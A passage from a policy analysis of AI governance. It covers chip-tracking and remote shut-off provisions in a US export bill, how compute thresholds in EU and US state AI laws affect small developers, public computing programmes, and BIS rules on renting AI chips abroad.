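The episode gives the association's warning some support, because the bill was only two months old and had no legal force. But China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its regulator had reasons to cast doubt on an American chip regardless of what Congress was discussing. Beijing was still hostile a year later, when it denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

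### Tracking, break-ins and remote shut-off

Tracking, remote shut-off and hacking are separate dangers, and a chip feature could create one without the others. The Chinese regulator, however, treated tracking and shut-off as parts of one threat, and Reber answered fears of hacking and shut-off together. The table shows how Huizenga's amendment deals with each danger.

| Fear | What the text requires | What the text permits |
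|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A way to verify that an exported chip has not gone to a forbidden country | A government record of every exported chip's location and user |
| A new way in for attackers | No particular software or hardware on the chip | New software or firmware, and later perhaps new hardware |
| Remote disabling | Nothing | Probably a shut-off mechanism at a later stage, since no clause forbids one |

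The fear of tracking is the best founded, because officials need only a yes or no for each chip to detect smuggling, but the amendment would let Commerce keep a record of where every exported chip is and who its "current end-user" is. Commerce could demand the information for this record from anyone involved in designing, selling, shipping or guarding the chips. The amendment doesn't define "end-user", so it is unclear whether the record for a rented chip would name the cloud provider or the provider's customer. If it named customers, the record would be close to the identity register that BIS proposed for cloud companies in 2024.

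Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. Officials could get much of that benefit by recording the number of chips at each site without naming customers.

The amendment limits who is exposed. It exempts all chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so the government would not track Americans' gaming computers. Commerce must also explain how its rules would work in countries whose privacy laws restrict data transfers, and offer flexibility where those laws make it necessary.

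Attackers could steal location records from whoever keeps them, or exploit a flaw in the software that answers the server. Reber supported his case with the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. The government would have held the keys. The precedent is awkward because the chip's best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users keep the government out. A stronger example comes from 2024, when hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into US telephone companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

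Good design can make the second kind of attack harder. The software on the chip only needs to sign a random number. If it accepts no other instructions and cannot read the chip's working memory, an attacker who impersonates the server gains little more than a signature. A general monitoring program that installs its own updates gives an attacker much more to exploit.

Huizenga's amendment tells Commerce to consult security and privacy experts before the first checks begin, but it doesn't explicitly require a study of whether a mechanism would introduce new vulnerabilities until a later assessment, due two years after the Act becomes law. The first mechanisms would become compulsory a year before that assessment is due. Congress could fix this by moving the study into Commerce's initial report, which is due after 210 days.

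Remote disabling would do the most damage if misused, since a single command could stop a hospital's or a bank's computers. A location check does not create this power, because a chip that fails to reply keeps working, though someone may have to report it.

The amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. But it does not forbid Commerce from requiring one. It leaves the department's other export powers intact, tells it to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, and lets it require stronger mechanisms afterwards. A customer in Riyadh or Jakarta who worried about a future American government would find an explicit ban on such requirements more reassuring.

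Foster's next proposal is likely to add to that worry. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require operators of advanced chips to have a licence and prevent a chip from connecting until someone had verified it. Officials could then shut down a data centre by refusing to renew its licence, without a kill switch.

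## Do compute thresholds spare smaller developers?

Foster's planned licences would apply to anyone who operates advanced chips, but most laws on AI models apply only above a compute threshold, partly to spare small developers. How well this works depends on how much it costs to reach the threshold, what the law requires above it, and whether firms below it rely on firms above it.

### Which side of the line is a model on?

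Developers can estimate the compute for a training run before they start, using the rule of thumb mentioned earlier:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The EU's AI Act places its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two models trained on the same data can fall on opposite sides of it:

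- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the line.
- 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above it.

The first case matches Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. The second is close to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

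The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many newer models use only a fraction of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold even though it has more parameters than the Llama model.

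The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also tell developers to count some compute used outside the main training run, including compute used to generate private training data, even data they throw away. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used a model of the same size to write extra training text, its total would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 26 trillion tokens. If it kept only the best tenth, it would have just 2.6 trillion of those tokens to train on.

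Other rules favour small developers. These developers don't have to count failed experiments, safety tests or the compute that went into a larger model whose outputs they use to train their own (distillation). The rules also allow their compute estimates to be off by up to 30%.

### The thresholds in law

The EU has two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market.

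California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for those that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to use nearly the same tests.

| Law and threshold | Main duties | Firms that modify others' models | Approximate reach |
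|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²³ FLOP | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Covered if they use more than a third of the original training compute | Many commercial and some academic models |
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | Also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model | Same one-third test | About 30 models from 12 developers in mid-2025 |
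| SB 53, 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish basic facts about new models, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Covered only if they use more than 10²⁶ FLOP themselves | Two known models in April 2025 |
| SB 53, 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same test, plus revenue | Probably about ten companies or fewer |
| RAISE Act, 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53, but with 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days | Similar to SB 53 | Mostly the same companies |

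The developer count comes from Epoch AI, and the figure for models above 10²⁶ FLOP comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Both count only publicly known models. The last two estimates of reach are rough because neither state publishes a list of the companies it covers.

These laws base their thresholds on the total number of operations in a training run. The American export rule of November 2026 instead uses total processing performance, which measures the speed of the chips. Some treaty proposals would set much lower limits on training.

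Developers can contest the extra duties triggered by the EU's upper compute threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will, and can argue at the same time that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The duties apply unless and until the Commission agrees. A small firm that contests them must therefore pay for expert arguments about its model while also preparing to comply.

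The EU's penalties are also harder on small firms. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the limit, so the maximum fine is 3% of turnover for a company with €10 billion in turnover but 75% for one with €20 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a start-up, but investors and insurers may still worry about it.

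### What a run at each threshold costs

Like earlier sections, the table assumes an H100 chip that runs at 30% of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour.

| Training run | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 94,000 | $190,000 | 4 days |
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (70 billion parameters) | 5.9 million | $12 million | 8 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.4 million | $19 million | 13 months |
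| 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (400 billion parameters) | 34 million | $67 million | 4 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 94 million | $190 million | 11 years |

Developers' own figures suggest these estimates are about right. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, and the same method gives 3.1 million. Meta reported 31 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and the method gives about 36 million. The rental price is less certain, and at $4 an hour every cost in the table would double. The costs in the table also exclude staff, data and the experiments that come before a final run, which together can easily cost more than the run.

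Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give much lower estimates of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶. They assume each H100 costs $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, their totals imply that each H100 runs at about 72% of its standard peak speed, well above what most developers achieve. Developers can get closer to these costs by using lower-precision numbers, which chips process faster. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so using lower precision makes the threshold cheaper to reach.

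The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold spares almost every start-up without large investors. A start-up that has raised perhaps $50 million could reach the 10²⁵ threshold, and universities and small companies can pass 10²³ on an ordinary research grant.

### Why fixed costs weigh more on small firms

Some compliance costs hardly change with a developer's size. Whether it has 30 employees or 30,000, a firm has to learn what the law requires, write a safety policy, set up a way to report incidents and hire people who can test models for dangerous abilities.

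There is no good public estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's systemic-risk rules. The nearest official figure comes from a 2021 study for the Commission on another part of the AI Act, the rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. It estimated that setting up the quality management system those rules require would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000. Testing a frontier model and protecting its weights from theft should cost considerably more.

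Suppose the systemic-risk duties require eight specialists at $250,000 a year each, plus $1 million a year for outside tests and security audits. The total of $3 million would add 16% to the $19 million training bill of a start-up that trains one model a year at 10²⁵ FLOP. A large laboratory with a training budget of $2 billion might spend ten times as much on compliance, which would add 1.5% to that budget. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the smallest firm it covered would be spending $190 million on training, and the same $3 million would add less than 2%.

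The start-up could also avoid the duties by training with slightly less compute. If it had planned a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, cutting the compute by 5% would save the whole $3 million, plus almost $1 million in chip rental. The model would be only slightly worse, since a 5% cut raises a language model's prediction error by about 0.3%, according to the trend that OpenAI researchers published in 2020.

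Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to evade because using less compute generally makes a model less capable. That is a good reason to expect developers to avoid large cuts in compute, but a developer just above the threshold can get below it with little loss of capability. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds give developers a reason besides expense to use less compute. This probably harms small firms only modestly, since they would be looking for cheaper methods anyway.

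Legal uncertainty also raises compliance costs. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following an official code of practice. Following a harmonised standard would give them a stronger advantage, a legal presumption that they comply, but the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates. A company with a large legal department can handle this uncertainty more easily than a start-up with one outside lawyer.

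### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

The best evidence on whether a European technology law can favour large companies comes from studies of the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, used by more than 27,000 popular websites. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most relative to their rivals. But the number of suppliers per website had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, so some of the damage may have been temporary.

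Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared young technology firms in the EU with similar firms in the United States before and after the law. The number of deals in the EU fell by about 18% relative to the American trend, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%. This method assumes that investment in the two places would otherwise have moved together. The study covers only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

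*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Many of the apps that left had few users, but the drop in new apps matters more because nobody can predict which ones will succeed.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) found that companies exposed to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lost about 8% of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice that share, while the largest showed no significant effect.

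These findings agree on the direction of the effect, but a compute threshold should do much less harm than the GDPR, which applies to nearly every business that handles personal data, including small ones. The EU's 10²³ threshold is the most similar law. Small firms can reach it, but its duties are fairly light. Some of the GDPR's effects also came from restrictions on data sharing, which advertising suppliers depend on and AI thresholds don't restrict.

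Under the GDPR, websites dropped small suppliers partly because they were unsure whether those suppliers complied, and buyers of AI models may do the same. A bank, for example, could prefer a well-known developer that has signed the EU's code of practice to a start-up that says it is below the threshold. GDPR studies can't show how common this will be, and the EU has been fining AI developers for too short a time to provide evidence.

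### Does compute track risk?

A threshold that spares small developers is a good policy only if their models are less dangerous. Heim and Koessler think compute is the best available first filter. Developers can calculate it before training begins, cloud providers can check it without seeing the model, and it rises with the developer's budget. Tests of what a model can do are better evidence of risk, but they are expensive and can't be run until the model exists.

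More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risk. Each link is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They would use it mainly to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine which further safeguards a developer needed.

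Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between training compute and capability is too weak and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Better data and training methods keep making small models more capable. Hooker notes that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperforms Falcon, an older model with 180 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker's point, though the gap is smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

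Hooker adds that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that vague rules for counting FLOP create loopholes. The Commission's guidelines have since closed some of these by specifying what to count. Hooker led the research laboratory of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that makes similar arguments in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere has a commercial interest in how thresholds are set, since it is much smaller than OpenAI or Google and may have to decide whether to train above the EU threshold.

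In the Falcon example, a newer model beat an older one with less compute, but this does not show that small models match the best models of their own time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If the aim is to examine unfamiliar abilities when they first appear, a high threshold still directs regulators to the right companies.

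A compute threshold works less well for abilities already known to be dangerous. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model that took 10²⁵ FLOP with about 5 × 10²³, one-twentieth as much. Within the estimate's margin of error, the fraction could be anywhere from one-seventh to less than one-hundredth. If the 2023 model was dangerous enough to regulate, its 2026 equivalent would be too, but a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would exempt it.

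Much of the disagreement is about what developers must do once they cross the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds for duties such as registration, where a mistake mainly means that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. It accepts that rules restricting how a developer may release a model need a careful comparison of costs and benefits. By that reasoning, an imprecise threshold is acceptable for California's lightest duties but harder to defend for the EU's upper tier, where a small developer that crosses it by accident could have to do millions of dollars' worth of testing and security work.

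### Cheaper training and moving thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers smaller firms each year because computing keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, a training run that costs $19 million today will cost less than $5 million in early 2031.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed compute thresholds. They project total spending on compute, divide it between training and other uses, and spread the training share across models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for models above 10²⁵ FLOP rises from about 30 in April 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median is 81. These are counts of models rather than developers, and a few large companies may account for many of them.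 Some of the models will never go on sale in the EU.

France and Germany asked the European Commission to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

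Technical progress gives the Commission reasons both to raise and to lower the compute threshold. Cheaper chips bring smaller firms over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but more efficient training lets firms build equally capable models below it, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler list both considerations but give no formula for combining them. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), prepared for the Commission, recommends regular reviews.

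Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by covering a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Kumar and Manning examine a similar threshold, set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, and expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would protect small developers well, but a developer planning a run would need to know the size of the largest one, which its developer probably keeps secret. Regulators would have to publish that figure, or at least the resulting threshold, which would reveal roughly how much compute the leader had used.

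Training compute also accounts for less of what a model can do than it did when lawmakers chose these thresholds, because developers now rely more on inference and on connecting models to software tools. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind staff, gives examples including a model with 4 billion parameters that performed as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini after researchers had it combine many attempts at each problem.

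A model trained below the threshold may become as powerful as one above it if it uses more computing power when it runs. This could help a small firm that cannot afford a frontier training run, but it makes thresholds less useful to regulators. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could make the whole threshold approach fail. The paper also notes that a model of GPT-4's generation might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing budget.

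A government could respond by also counting the compute used to run a model. Whether a customer crossed the threshold would then depend on how they used the model, and a small company that had never trained one could cross it by running a rented model on a hard problem. This would undo much of the protection that thresholds offer small firms.

### Company size as an alternative

Some researchers would regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering developers that spend very large amounts on AI research, for example $1 billion a year. Goemans and colleagues recommend regulating organisations as well as models. A test based on company size spares small firms by design and does not need to change each time engineers find a new way to improve a model.

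California's revenue test treats a well-funded company with no products as small. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. It could pay for several runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and still face only California's lighter duties. A test based on research spending would count it as large. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* develops another option for the Commission, counting users, but that would miss a dangerous model that its developer had not yet released.

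A size test can also exempt the wrong firms for safety purposes. A small company that trains a highly capable model cheaply may have less security and fewer safety staff than Google. California's combination handles this fairly well because it requires basic information and incident reports from small frontier developers, which cost little, and a full safety framework only from large ones.

### Firms and academics that build on others' models

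Most small AI companies adapt existing models rather than train large ones from scratch. A European Commission spokesperson told The Stack that such companies should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). The EU therefore treats a firm that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

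Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of the original compute, and costs about $800. To reach a third, the firm would need 5 trillion tokens and about $4 million. Even then, it would have to document only its own changes, unless the original model was in the systemic-risk category.

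The protection for firms that modify a model shrinks when the original developer keeps its compute secret. A firm's limit is normally a third of the compute used for the original model, but a firm that cannot find out or estimate that figure must use a third of the legal threshold instead. If a laboratory used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a model with systemic risk, this would lower the limit from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 50 times lower and costs about $6 million to reach. Regulators could fix this by telling firms whether they are over the true limit, without publishing the original total.

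A different rule could apply to firms that do no training. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, and another company puts the model into a product there anyway, the Commission regards the second company as the model's provider. A start-up in this position would have to document how the model was trained and summarise the training data, although it did not do the training and has never seen the data. In practice, it would have to choose another model. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models already withholds rights from companies based in the EU.

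Open models are especially important to researchers and small firms, because anyone can download and change them without paying. The EU exempts developers of open models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP from most of the paperwork, but still requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A developer loses the exemption if it charges commercial users, limits the model to research or requires a special licence from companies with many customers. Many start-ups rely on these arrangements to make money from a model they otherwise give away.

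The exemption does not cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that must assess and reduce a model's risks has less reason to publish the weights, since it cannot control what others do with them. If some developers therefore withhold the weights of their largest models, academics will lose access to them even though no rule applies to academics directly. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and developers also keep models closed for commercial reasons.

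Higher prices are a smaller concern. If a laboratory with $10 billion in revenue spent $30 million on compliance and passed all of it on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.3%. Small firms that build on these models also benefit, because the AI Act requires developers to tell them what the models can do and where they fail.

### Can public computing make up the difference?

Governments also try to help small developers directly by giving them computing time. The largest programmes for researchers and start-ups are the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in the United States, Britain's AI Research Resource, and the EU's AI factories, which pair public supercomputers with technical support.

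| Programme | Capacity | Applications met | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Roughly 5,000 H100s' worth at its launch in 2024 | 35 projects in the first round and about 600 by late 2025 | The National Science Foundation, with other agencies and the companies that donate resources |
| EU AI factories | 19 sites chosen by late 2025; the largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips | 4 of 94 applicants in a 2024 contest for start-ups that preceded the factories | EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and member states, and the countries that host the machines |
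| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 AI chips, and Dawn in Cambridge about 1,000 | Success rate unclear | The science ministry and the national research funding body |

The chips in these rows total about 35,000, or 0.6% of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to five leading developers. The comparison is rough because the EU has other machines, all three programmes plan to expand, and JUPITER also serves climate scientists and physicists.

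If Isambard-AI did nothing else, it could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten weeks and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. No public body is likely to give one start-up the whole machine for that long. The four winners of the EU contest shared 8 million chip-hours, and each winner's 2 million would support a training run of about 7 × 10²³ FLOP on the machines available. That is a lot of computing for a small company and enough to exceed the EU's lower threshold, but it is less than a tenth of the upper one.

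Public computing does little to offset the cost of complying with frontier rules. It lowers the price of training for developers, most of whom have no duties under those rules. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP still has to pay for its own lawyers and security. Governments could reduce compliance costs more directly by offering free model tests or a standard safety policy that small firms could copy.

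The programmes do more for academics, who have less money than start-ups and no product to sell. Apertus is an example of what a project can achieve when a government commits enough capacity to it. The Swiss team trained the model on a public supercomputer, using compute within a factor of two of the EU's upper threshold, and published its weights and training details.

A threshold treats every developer below it alike, while a public computing programme needs officials or reviewers to decide whose project gets chips. Applicants have to describe unpublished research to people who may know their rivals, and projects that fit a government's priorities have an advantage. NAIRR also depends partly on donations from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, so some researchers learn to work with the products of firms that already dominate the market. California may offer another model. SB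 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the state still has to fund it.

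## Which cloud providers gain when governments restrict access to chips?

Start-ups and researchers who cannot get time on a public machine usually rent from a cloud company, and three companies have most of the market. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon had 29% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, followed by Microsoft with 20%, Google with 13% and Alibaba with about 4%.

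In its final decision on the British cloud market in July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30% to 40% of spending on infrastructure services, while Google took 5% to 10%. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The authority blamed the fees that providers charge for moving data out, technical differences between clouds, and Microsoft's higher prices for some of its software when customers run it on a rival's machines. Its inquiry group recommended that it consider using its newer powers over digital markets to set rules of conduct for Amazon and Microsoft.

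AI has let smaller companies enter the cloud market. CoreWeave and other neoclouds grew quickly by renting out Nvidia chips when the largest providers did not have enough. Those providers can still sell storage, databases and office software when they are short of chips, but neoclouds have little else to offer. Rules that ration chips or delay their delivery therefore threaten neoclouds most.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

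In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, BIS published a rule that would have limited AI chip sales to most of the world. The rule sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Limit on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan | None for companies based there |
| Middle | Most other countries, including Singapore, India, Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027, apart from small orders and approved operators |
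| Bottom | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Almost no sales |

A company in the middle group could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's quota. To buy more, it had to compete for part of the quota or become an approved operator.

Companies based in the top group could apply for "universal" approval, which would have let them install chips throughout the middle group without separate licences or using up any country's quota. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top group and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies based in the middle group could apply only for "national" approval, which covered one country at a time and limited them to about 320,000 H100s in each by the end of 2027.

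Both kinds of approval required meeting security standards that the US government sets for its own cloud suppliers. The largest American providers already met them because they sell to federal agencies. A Malaysian start-up would have had to spend a lot to meet them before it had rented out any chips.

The percentage limits also favoured large providers. A provider with 300,000 H100s' worth of computing power could have placed only 21,000 in one middle-group country, while a provider with 2 million could have placed 140,000, almost three times the quota that all the unapproved companies there had to share.

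Some of the companies likely to gain from the rule still objected to it. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote that it would shrink the world chip market for American firms by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. That was surely an exaggeration, since the rule put no limit on sales to the top group, where much of the demand is, and only capped sales to the middle group. But Oracle had good reason to worry about the 7% limit because it was planning a large expansion in Malaysia. Nvidia, which would have sold fewer chips, complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret.

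In January, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company could meet the rule's security standards. In February, he asked the new Trump administration to keep those standards and drop the numerical caps. That would have freed Microsoft from the caps that held it back while keeping the standards, which its smaller rivals would find the hardest part of the rule to satisfy.

Allied governments objected to the country groups. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, and two senior European commissioners protested on behalf of the other 17. A Polish cloud provider would have faced a quota that a German competitor would not, although both sell in the EU's single market.

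BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's duties began, that it would not enforce the rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it only in November 2026 and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. In the meantime, Morrison Foerster note, companies could not be sure whether the parts that repeated older BIS guidance still applied. Nobody can measure how the rule would have affected competition, but its design shows how a security standard and a percentage cap can together favour the largest firms.

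### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The rule that replaced it, in force since 19 November 2026, closes a gap between buying chips and renting them. BIS had required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world since 2023, according to BIS guidance summarised in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But it had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia.

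Under the new rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and Sudan, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS decides applications case by case.

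"A large amount" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or just under 95 eight-chip servers. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit.

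This is a small installation by AI standards. Renting 758 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million. At 30% efficiency, these chips would take 17 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. They would draw about one megawatt, whereas Malaysia's 117 data centres have an average maximum demand of about 200 megawatts, according to figures in Mustaffa (2026), *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) concludes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the limit covers almost any AI data centre.

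BIS counts data centres as one when their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between linked sites. A provider that supplies 300 H100s to Chinese-owned companies from each of three such sites is supplying 900 and needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to these customers from the rest. That would make compliance easier to prove but lose some of the efficiency of pooling chips.

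The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for Indonesian banks and later rents them to Alibaba, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

### Checking owners and workloads

To comply with the rule, a provider has to know who owns its customers. The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but BIS also expects data centres to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. A Singaporean start-up with a Chinese minority investor might not count towards the limit, yet its provider would still have to identify the investor and assess the stake.

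These checks affect fewer people than the identity checks BIS proposed in 2024, since providers without advanced AI chips don't have to run them. But they can be more intrusive for the companies they affect. Start-ups often keep their list of shareholders private, and a cloud provider that also invests in start-ups, as the hyperscalers do, could use the list commercially. If BIS counts all the covered customers at a site together, as its wording suggests, providers will have to check small customers as well as large ones.

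The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. The exemption can be worth a lot of money. In 2026, Thailand approved a $24.8 billion infrastructure project for TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese (Yicai Global, *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026).

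However, the exception applies to particular systems rather than whole companies. ByteDance's provider could rent it 5,000 chips to rank videos without a licence, but would need one if ByteDance used them to train a chatbot. The provider can't distinguish these uses by checking who owns the customer, so it also needs some evidence of what the chips are doing. Telemetry may not be enough, because developers train recommender systems and language models on the same kinds of chip, and nobody has published a test of whether a classifier can distinguish the two. Providers will probably rely on a promise from the customer in the contract, which costs little and reveals little about the customer's work but is easy to break.

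American providers face the same control when they serve Chinese-owned customers overseas. Their advantage comes from a different part of the rule.

### The same purchase by two companies

BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone there will divert them. It exempts chips for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, as long as the party exporting or transferring the chips files reports on the shipments (Morrison Foerster). These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

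Suppose a Malaysian cloud provider and an American hyperscaler each order 4,000 H100s for a site in Johor, Malaysia's main data centre hub. Neither plans to serve Chinese-owned customers. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, each order would bring in up to $192,000 a day, or about $70 million a year.

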